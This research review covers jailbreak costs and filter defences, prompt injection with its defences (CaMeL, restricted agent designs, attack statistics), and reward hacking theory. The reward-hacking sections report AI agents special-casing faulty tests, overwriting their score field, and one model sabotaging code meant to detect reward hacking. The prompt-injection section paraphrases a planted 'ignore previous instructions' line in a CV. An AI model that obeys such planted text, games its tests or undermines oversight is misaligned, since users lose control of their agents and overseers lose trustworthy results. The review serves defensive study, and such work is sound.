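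Other results from the Institute show that this progress was uneven. For one model, an expert needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for another kind of request. The time needed for the same kind of request also differed about tenfold between two recent models from different companies. More capable models were not much more resistant to attack. Across the models in a public competition, scores on a science test accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. The Institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

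The differences between companies are what one would expect if the failure came from immature technology. But the AI Security Institute's testers still succeeded against every system they tested. In February 2026 the Institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation also makes expert hours a less reliable measure of security, since a search that takes a person a week may take a computer much less time.

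### Filters around the model

Anthropic's filters are among the best documented. Cunningham and colleagues, all of whom worked at the company, describe a system that checks each exchange in two stages. The first is a probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the language model has already calculated while writing its answer, so it needs almost no extra computation. If the probe's score is high enough, a second language model examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. About 5.5 per cent of real traffic reached the second stage.

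Combining the probe and the second model works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. Engineers rely on the same kind of redundancy in airliners, and in both cases it fails when all the redundant parts fail together. An attacker looks specifically for inputs on which both the probe and the second model fail.

Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to attack this system and three earlier ones. The testers had to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as serious if it answered more than five of the questions in at least half the detail that an undefended model would give.

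| Filter system | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap filter followed by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| A probe followed by a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because that system also faced the fewest attempts, about 198,000. If universal jailbreaks had been as common as in the first system, testers would have found about 1.1 on average, and none about a third of the time. The paid testers also found no universal jailbreak in the third system, but experts outside that programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

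The evidence about usefulness is stronger. An earlier generation of the filters had refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic and added 23 per cent to computing costs, which made it hard to deploy. In a month-long trial, the final system flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges and needed about a fortieth of the computation of the second system in the table. Scientists may notice it more than other users, since probes flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other filters did. Still, developers can evidently make jailbreaks much harder in a few dangerous fields without making a model much less useful.

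### Endless patching or a rising price

Williams-King and colleagues predict that attackers will keep winning until developers build safety into models from the start. They see safety training as a process of patching each jailbreak after someone finds it, while many similar ones remain. They compare this to the long effort to repair memory errors in C and C++, which achieved little until programmers changed languages. A new jailbreak is only a new piece of text, so it takes less work than a new defence, which requires research and training. Defences against jailbreaks have often failed adaptive tests, as most image defences did.

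Their argument is mainly about safety training, and it is strongest there. They also say that a defender can escape such a contest by investing enough to make attacks expensive. Layered safeguards are meant to do this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, similarly argues that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. As the head of Anthropic, he has an interest in this view.

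The best comparison of what jailbreaks cost is *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI. FAR.AI used an automated toolkit to run several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models, then estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, 58 dollars was enough for a jailbreak that worked in every field tested, and 24 dollars for one limited to cyberattacks. A universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than 300 dollars. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than 14,000 dollars.

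FAR.AI concludes that the gap is fixable, because every weakness it found belongs to a known class that other companies already defend against. This is convincing for the two weaker models. It doesn't show that any weaknesses that remain in the two stronger ones can be fixed, because FAR.AI used known building blocks and assumed an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert's help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

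The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its release, because of a jailbreak concerning cybersecurity. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak, and FAR.AI published its favourable result a month later. The episode shows that a developer who controls access to a model can withdraw it, repair its defences and release it again within weeks, although a pessimist would call the repair one more patch.

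Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the claim that jailbreaks will always be possible with the claim that they will always be too easy to find. The proofs support the first claim for models that rely on safety training alone, and the Institute's record makes it a reasonable guess for systems with filters. Neither proof addresses the second claim. How hard jailbreaks need to be to find depends on who is attacking and what they could do with the answers. A price of 14,000 dollars would discourage most individuals but no government, and many criminal groups could afford it.

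The effort needed to find a jailbreak is a better measure than the share of attacks that still succeed, since an attacker needs only one success. But one person can find a jailbreak and share it with thousands of others, so making jailbreaks hard to find protects the public only if the developer also finds and closes each one quickly.

### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can run a copy on their own computer. Users can leave out the filters that protect other models, and the developer cannot ban them or repair copies they have already downloaded. The Institute reports that people can also remove the trained refusals cheaply. Its experts needed about 20 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one.

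This limits what safeguards on the best models can achieve. In July 2026 the Institute found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, even a perfect safeguard on a closed model would delay general access to a dangerous ability by only about that long. The Institute calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer" and argues that it is worth having because it gives people time to strengthen their defences. A few months may be enough to repair a known software flaw, but probably not to prepare a country for a new biological threat.

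Removing dangerous material from the training data is the main safeguard that stays with a model after someone downloads it. In October 2026 the Institute reported that this was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, which are more specialised than chatbots. But the protection did not necessarily survive further training, which anyone with the parameters and suitable data can do.

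## Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, the attack usually comes from someone whose text the model reads on the user's behalf, whereas a jailbreak comes from the user. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to assess whether each CV meets a job's requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. If the model follows that line, it has treated data as an instruction.

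The damage here is one undeserved interview, but it can be much worse with agents, models that can use tools to send email, run programs or make payments. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher quoted in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), points out that an injection that once produced only a bad answer can now set off a chain of real actions.

### The agency's argument

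David C argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, so a parameterised query can guarantee that nothing in a name field becomes an instruction. A language model has no such division, because it receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Developers can train the model to give priority to its instructions, mark the data, or scan it for attacks, but these methods impose a distinction on a technology that does not have one. He concludes that developers should treat the model as "inherently confusable" and limit the harm it can do.

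The premise about databases is correct. The premise about tokens is true of today's models, but it does not follow that no boundary is possible. Predicting the next token determines only the form of a model's output and leaves the content almost entirely open, so a model that always answered as if the planted line were absent would still be predicting tokens.

A better reason for pessimism is that a language model cannot set the CV aside while it interprets its instructions, as a database can with the name in a query, because the score has to depend on what the CV says. The boundary would have to let the CV influence the score as evidence but not as a command, and nobody has defined that difference precisely enough for a machine to enforce it. A guarantee is therefore unlikely soon, but it is still "impossible" only in Yudkowsky's weaker sense.

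### Building a boundary into the model

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, tried to build the boundary between instructions and data into the architecture. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, and a word normally gets the same numbers whether it appears in an instruction or in a CV. ASIDE groups each data token's numbers into pairs and changes every pair (*a*, *b*) to (−*b*, *a*), a quarter turn. This makes data tokens distinguishable from the network's first layer onward, and nothing an attacker writes can change that.

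Zverev and colleagues gave the models ordinary training, without any examples of attacks. Averaged across the models, the success rate of injections fell on four sets of tests, from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent, 15.3 to 8.8, 45.6 to 28.1, and 45 to 36. The models were small and the attacks were fixed, so these results do not show how a current product would perform against an attacker who adapts. The injections that still succeeded show that a model can have reliable information about which text is data and still sometimes follow instructions in it.

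Training has achieved more. Meta-SecAlign, until recently the best-defended open model, had reported success rates below 10 per cent against fixed attacks, but adaptive tests later raised them above 95 per cent. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, trace part of this weakness to the training formula. Developers make each training example by planting an instruction in a clean text, and Meta-SecAlign's training in effect maximises

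average reward − *k* × (distance from the undefended model's answers to the altered text)

The undefended model often obeys the planted instruction, so the second term pulls the new model back towards obeying it. Su and colleagues attributed the harmful answers that survive safety training to a similar term. SecPO instead measures the distance from the answers the undefended model gives to the clean text. The developers have that text because they planted the instruction themselves. Chen and colleagues also trained on much stronger attacks, choosing the best of up to 240 candidates.

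Chen and colleagues tested the new model on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks in which attackers plant text to hijack an assistant. With 800 tries per task, the attacker hijacked the new model on 8.8 per cent of tasks and Meta-SecAlign on 78.8 per cent. The new model did about as well as the undefended one on nine tests of usefulness. Better training cut the hijacking rate ninefold, so much of the earlier failure was due to the technology's immaturity. But they were testing their own defence, and Meta-SecAlign had also looked good until people attacked it harder.

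Training a model on more attacks does not always protect it better. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH universities. They used two automated tools to attack the same small model, then retrained a copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks. New attacks later succeeded on up to 47.5 per cent of test tasks against the copy trained on 7,132 attacks, compared with up to 27.5 per cent against the copy trained on 4,282. The same pattern appeared in three of four setups.

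The researchers think the larger collection was mostly rewordings of a few tricks. The test had only 40 tasks, of which attackers hijacked 19 after training on the larger collection and 11 after training on the smaller one. Simple attacks had beaten the original model on all 40, so the larger collection probably still helped, though less than the smaller one. When the researchers rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques and trained the model to check each action against the user's request, persistent attackers succeeded on at most 10 per cent of the same tasks. The weakness looks like a flaw in training practice that developers can fix.

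### CaMeL and an assistant that reads email

Other defences assume that the model will sometimes obey planted text, and limit what can happen when it does. In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models, one that acts and one that reads. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich developed this idea into a design called CaMeL in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *CaMeLoT*.

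Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise today's emails from suppliers and send the summary to john@company.com. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the payroll file to an outside address. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

1. A *privileged* model, which sees the request but none of the emails, writes a short program:

   `emails = read_emails("suppliers", "today")`
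   `summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these", emails)`
   `send_email("john@company.com", summary)`

2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary. The interpreter stores the summary without showing it to the privileged model.
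4. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies the developer's security policies. It might check that the address came from the user and that John is allowed to read everything the summary draws on.

The planted instruction may well fool the quarantined model, but the program has no step that forwards the payroll file, and no wording in an email can add one. CaMeL therefore provides the kind of guarantee for the choice of actions that a parameterised query provides for a database.

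The summary's content has no such protection. A planted line could make the quarantined model leave out a complaint or give a false bank account number, and John might act on the summary.

Requests that depend more on the content of the emails are harder to protect. If the user asks the assistant to write to an address mentioned in a message, an attacker may be able to substitute another address. The labels can catch this, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, but only if a developer has written a suitable policy. The user might also ask the assistant to reply to an email with the information its sender wants. That reply has to draw on private messages and go to someone who may be the attacker. A policy that keeps private messages from outsiders would also block legitimate replies unless the user approved each one.

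### What CaMeL costs

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models with attacks that adapted to each defence. Attacks on CaMeL succeeded at most 1.8 per cent of the time. On one model, PIGuard, a filter that scans incoming text for injections, stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0 per cent of the adaptive ones.

CaMeL also made the assistants much less useful. Without any attack, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 70.2 per cent of its tasks undefended and 40.4 per cent with CaMeL. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 63.2 to 28.1 per cent. On four of the five models, CaMeL reduced task completion more than any other defence did. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended assistant. Model size may explain part of this disagreement, since CaMeL's planner has to write a program that will work on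 data it cannot see, and small models are worse at that.

Some of the loss in performance may come from immaturity too. ROPE, another defence that tracks where information comes from, lowered performance by at most 7 percentage points in the same tests. Ma and some of the same colleagues designed ROPE, so others should repeat the comparison.

CaMeL's guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent delegated work to others, each with its own CaMeL protection. Text that one agent had treated as untrusted became part of its request to another agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own protection, and 0.0 per cent when the agents also passed untrusted data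 through a separate channel. The extra protection made the system somewhat less useful, though only modestly for the strongest models.

### Six ways to restrict an agent

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They ask instead which restricted agents would be both useful and safe. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs:

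| Design | Restriction | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, but the agent can do only what is on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its actions before reading outside text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a narrow answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
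| Dual model | One model plans without seeing outside text, and another reads it without tools | Corrupt what the reading model writes |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the deletion |

Under a simpler rule, which Fogel attributes to Meta, an agent working without human approval should have at most two of three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to communicate with outsiders. The email assistant has all three. Fogel considers the rule helpful but incomplete, because some attacks work with only two.

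Asking the user to confirm each important action is another option. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend it where practical, but warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

### Claims that an agent cannot check

Even a perfect boundary between data and instructions would not completely solve prompt injection. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether that claim is true.

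If the agent cannot check an approval, it sees exactly the same thing whether the approval is real or forged, so it must pay with the same probability *p* in both cases. It then refuses a real approval with probability 1 − *p* and pays on a forged one with probability *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, and no training can reduce their sum.

The proof applies only where the agent cannot tell the cases apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it does not establish how often this happens. A signed approval or a call to the department head would let the agent distinguish the cases. The proof applies equally to a human clerk and to any other agent with limited knowledge.

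In one of their experiments, an automated attacker wrote emails that got an assistant to send an email in 96.7 per cent of cases, although the user had asked only for something like a summary. Unoptimised emails succeeded in 0.67 per cent. This is a serious failure of the model's judgement, but it is comparatively easy to fix, because a plan drawn up from the user's request alone would have contained no step for sending email.

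### Attack rates in 2026

Developers' own figures have improved quickly, but they vary greatly with the setting and the number of tries. According to VentureBeat's summary of the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8 per cent for a single attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th, or 57.1 per cent by the 200th with extra safeguards.

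VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that, according to the May system card for Opus 4.8, attacks on a browser agent succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios for Opus 5, released in July. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a low failure rate for GPT-5.6 against attacks typed into the chat and a higher one against attacks that arrived through tools and outside content.

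The largest outside test was a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, with support from AI developers and the British and American government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent's reply to the user showed no sign of it. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. All 13 models now have newer successors. The Decoder reports that on another Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 tries fell from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5.

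The success rate of single attempts can lead readers to underestimate or overestimate the risk from repeated attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a Gray Swan test of very strong attacks, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, the last two figures would be 38 and 99 per cent. The model must therefore have been quite secure in some situations and weak in others, and an attacker can look for the weak ones.

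A run of failed attacks is also limited evidence that a system is secure. Willison (2026) discusses an assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts, and takes this as a sign that training has made injections much harder. He still advises against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage. After 6,000 independent failures, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 0.05 per cent. At that rate, a planted web page read by a million agents would hijack about 500 of them. A more skilled attacker might succeed more often.

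### Which agents cannot be rid of it

Nobody has proved that a language model must sometimes obey planted text, and attack rates have fallen too fast to call their present level inherent. But every boundary inside a model so far is a learned tendency that an attacker may get past, so David C's conclusion is a reasonable working assumption about the model. The conclusion does not apply to the whole system, because CaMeL can stop planted text from adding actions even when that text fools the model that reads it.

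Whether the failure is inherent to an agent therefore depends on what the agent is for. An assistant that summarises supplier emails loses little if a program fixes its actions in advance. Ma and colleagues' benchmark also includes a request to do all the tasks on a to-do list at a web address, which leaves the choice of actions to outside text. Attacks on one model protected by PIGuard succeeded on 54.2 per cent of such requests, compared with 17.3 per cent of requests that specified everything. If strangers can edit the list, no design can both let the assistant do whatever the list says and protect the user from what strangers write there. The developer can still limit such an assistant to reversible actions, or have a person approve the others.

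## Reward hacking

Reward hacking, unlike jailbreaks and prompt injections, does not require an attacker, because training by reward is a search for behaviour that scores well, whether or not the designers would want it.

### A boat race and a faulty test

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant finishing the race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the targets reappear. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over the same three targets each time they came back. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) recounts that the boat kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, yet it scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

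Training produced the circling in small steps. The program began with random moves, some of which happened to hit a target, and the algorithm made those moves more likely. Circling earned points faster than racing, so the algorithm kept reinforcing it. Nothing in training compared the boat's behaviour with the aim of finishing the race.

For models that write software, the usual proxy is whether a program passes a set of automated tests. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that every correct program failed it. Suppose a program has to return the larger of two numbers, but the faulty test expects 3 when given 3 and 7. An honest agent can submit a correct program that fails this test, or report the fault. A cheating agent can add a line that returns 3 for that pair of numbers,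 so that the program passes every test even though it is wrong.

Vaid's instructions forbade such tricks, but 7 per cent of the agents that ran on one OpenAI model and worked alone used them anyway. Vaid tested finished models without training them, so the experiment shows a tendency the model already had. In training, a reward for passing tests would reinforce the extra line, just as points reinforced circling in the lagoon.

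### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

The CoastRunners score was computed correctly, but it measured the wrong thing. In other cases, the designers reward the right thing, but the training environment lets the model get the reward improperly.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments with both kinds of flaw. In one, models submitted their code to an automated grading system with security holes, and learned to change the field that held their score. This is an ordinary bug, and a programmer can fix it by putting the score out of the model's reach. In another, the reward for a summary was how many words and phrases it shared with a reference text. The models learned to write summaries that scored well but were less coherent and useful. Tighter security would not have helped there, because the models were producing what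 the reward measured.

The distinction is useful but not sharp. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), point out that a reward could in principle penalise tampering too, if it took the effects of tampering into account. The CoastRunners score might also have worked well on a course where the targets did not reappear. And fixing one kind of flaw can expose the other. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that were rewarded for damaging enemy units in the game StarCraft II. Some units have shields that recover, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units. After the researchers fixed this flaw in the reward, the agents broke the simulator.

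### Three behaviours and their scores

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, and it may choose among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Write *J*(*π*) for the total reward that policy *π* earns on average. A proxy and the true reward are *hackable*, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies *π* and *π*′ such that

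*J*_proxy(*π*) < *J*_proxy(*π*′) and *J*_true(*π*) > *J*_true(*π*′)

In other words, some change of behaviour raises the proxy score and lowers the true one.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares equally about all three rooms, so the true score is the number of clean rooms. The table compares this score with two simpler proxies.

| Behaviour | True score | Proxy that counts only the attic | Proxy that counts the attic and bedroom |
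|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean all three rooms | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic, the attic-only proxy rises from 0 to 1 while the true score falls from 2 to 1, so that proxy is hackable. The proxy that counts two rooms never reverses the true order, whatever combinations of rooms are compared. It gives these two behaviours equal scores, but the definition allows ties.

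Small changes in how much the owner values each room can determine whether a proxy is hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts clean rooms is not hackable. It becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

A hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking. A robot rewarded only for cleaning the attic might still clean the whole house, since that scores just as well.

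### When a safe proxy exists

The two-room proxy is safe only if the robot always does the same thing. A robot that always cleans just the attic earns 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true score. A robot that cleans the attic and kitchen nine times out of ten, and otherwise does nothing, averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 on the true score. The proxy gives the higher score to the worse robot, so allowing random choices makes it hackable.

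Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens very generally. Their theorem covers sets of policies that contain an *open set*, meaning they include some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

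The reason is geometric. A policy's average reward is the sum, over all situations and actions, of the reward for each action multiplied by its visit count, which is how often the policy takes that action in that situation (later visits usually count for less). If each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, then each reward rises most steeply in one fixed direction. When the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ, some small step from any point in an open set raises the proxy and lowers the true reward while staying inside the set.

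Considering only policies with near-optimal proxy scores, or only nearly deterministic policies, does not help because both sets contain open sets. The theorem doesn't strictly cover neural networks, since their limited number of parameters prevents them from making every small change independently. But the same problem arises whenever some adjustment of the parameters raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Finding a proxy that rules out every such adjustment seems unlikely for realistic tasks.

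The result is more encouraging for a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues stated that there is always a nontrivial, unhackable proxy that does not simply copy the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this also requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line. For example, with two policies, any reward ranks one above the other or scores them equally. If the true reward ranks the first higher, a nontrivial proxy with a different ranking must rank the second higher, which makes it hackable. The same is true of any number of policies on one line, because each reward rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant along it.

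The corrected theorem implies that designers can avoid hackability by limiting an agent to a fixed list of behaviours. It is less help in finding the proxy. The proof gradually alters the true reward until two policies that had different scores are tied, but designers who resort to a proxy don't know the true reward.

Neither theorem measures how much harm hacking does or how likely training is to produce it. A proxy counts as hackable even if it reverses the order of only two nearly equal policies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may be too strict, and noted in 2022 that developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice by taking some care.

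### Hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", whatever training method or form of evaluation developers use. They adapt an economic model from 1991 in which employees neglect the parts of their job that the employer cannot measure.

In their model, work has *N* separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and the evaluation covers only *K* of them. The agent divides a limited amount of effort *B* among the qualities, and effort *e*ᵢ produces an amount *g*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ) of quality *i*, with diminishing returns. The agent behaves as if it were maximising

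*v*₁*g*₁(*e*₁) + *v*₂*g*₂(*e*₂) + … + *v*_N *g*_N(*e*_N)

where the weights are

*v*ᵢ = *λr*ᵢ + (1 − *λ*)*w*ᵢ for a quality that the evaluation covers

*v*ᵢ = (1 − *λ*)*w*ᵢ for a quality that it misses

Here *w*ᵢ is how much the designer values the quality, *r*ᵢ is how much the evaluation rewards it, and *λ*, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Qualities the evaluation misses always have the lowest weight relative to their value, so the agent puts too little effort into them.

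Suppose two qualities are equally valuable but the evaluation covers only one of them, with *w* = *r* = 1 and *g*(*e*) = √*e*. The best division of effort is half and half. If *λ* is 0.5, the agent puts 80 per cent of its effort into the covered quality, and the work loses about 5 per cent of its value. If *λ* is 0.9, the agent puts in 99 per cent and the loss is about 23 per cent. If *λ* is 0.1, the split is 55 to 45 and the loss is only 0.14 per cent. So even if some distortion is inevitable in this model, it can be very small.

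Wang and Huang's model makes predictions that developers could test. It predicts that an agent will overdo whatever the evaluation rewards more than the designer values it. If raters reward agreement too much, for example, the agent will flatter its users. Wang and Huang also predict that hacking gets worse as agents gain tools, because pairs of tools can interact in ways that need separate checks. They put the number of qualities to check at *T* + *αT*(*T* − 1)/2 or more, where *T* is the number of tools and *α* is the share of pairs that interact. If *α* is 0.2 and the evaluation covers one quality per tool, it covers at most 53 per cent of the qualities with 10 tools and 9 per cent with 100. They suggest giving the same AI model different numbers of tools and measuring the qualities that the evaluation misses, but have not yet done so.

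The claim that reward hacking follows from finite evaluation itself is weaker than it looks. Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score covers only one quality, however sophisticated the evaluator. But in their model, the designer's goal is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities. A score equal to that sum would satisfy their assumption of finite evaluation, and an agent that maximised it would divide its effort exactly as the designer wants. The distortion comes from the formula for *v*ᵢ, which assumes that the score leaves out something the designer values. That is usually true in practice, but it depends on how good the score is, and people can improve a score.

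Wang and Huang define "hacking" broadly enough to include a programmer writing correct code with too few comments. Their model also describes human employees. It explains why an agent neglects what nobody checks, but does little to explain why an agent would write a special case to fool a test. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will start to undermine the evaluation itself, but they present this as unproved.

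Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, also consider the problem structural, because a simple score gives the same mark to very different behaviour. A checker that grades only the final answer gives the same mark to a valid derivation and an invented one that reach the same answer, and training then favours whichever is easier to produce.

### Learned rewards and rare answers

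Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its predictions as the reward instead of writing one themselves. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas summarises a 2025 mathematical analysis of whether an accurate reward model guarantees good behaviour.

If the training data include every situation, a reward model with a small enough average error will lead to a good policy. But the error may have to be impossibly small, because the allowable error depends on how rare the rarest situation is in the data.

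Suppose the reward model scores answers from 0 to 1, and developers accept an average error of 0.001. Harmful answers in some odd style, such as one with an emoji in place of every space, make up one in 10,000 training examples. If the reward model gives these answers 1 when they deserve 0, its average error rises by only 0.0001, so the developers will probably not notice. Training by reward then favors high-scoring answers and may lead the model to adopt this style. More data cannot rule this out if there are enough bad styles, because with 10,000 separate styles, at least one must make up no more than a ten-thousandth of any training set. The usual penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model does not always prevent this either.

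This worst-case result proves that a reward model with a dangerous error could pass the accuracy test, but not that training would produce one. Lukas calls it weak evidence that basic alignment methods are not yet mature enough for high-stakes uses.

### Repairing the reward, or its side effects

Many individual hacks have had simple fixes. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that earned rewards for seeing new screens in the game Pokémon Red, but stopped exploring and watched animated flowers and water instead. Its designer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the program resumed exploring. In another experiment, people judged from video whether a robot hand had grasped an object, and the robot learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

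Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automated this kind of repair. Their method keeps the designer's proxy and learns a correction to add to it:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Compare examples of its behaviour with examples from a reference policy, such as an imitation of a few human demonstrations, and record which of each pair is better.
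3. Adjust the correction to fit these judgements. Where the original proxy already ranked a pair correctly, leave it alone as far as possible. Where it ranked them wrongly, lower the reward for the worse behaviour instead of raising it for the better one.
4. Train again on the corrected reward, and repeat.

The method was tested on four simulated tasks with known hacks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and watering tomatoes. In the traffic task, the proxy is the average speed of vehicles, and self-driving cars raise it by blocking a slip road so that nobody else can join the motorway. Averaged over three training runs per task, the method's final policies matched or beat those from every other method tested, and did better than the reference policy on all four tasks. After only two corrections, the method was well ahead on three tasks and level with the best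 alternative on traffic.

The judgements were simulated using the true reward, so they were more reliable than human feedback on a hard task would be. Further training on the repaired insulin reward eventually made the policy worse, which suggests that the repair had not removed every flaw. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the repaired reward is unhackable once the policy stops changing, but their proof covers only the final policy and the reference policy.

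In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

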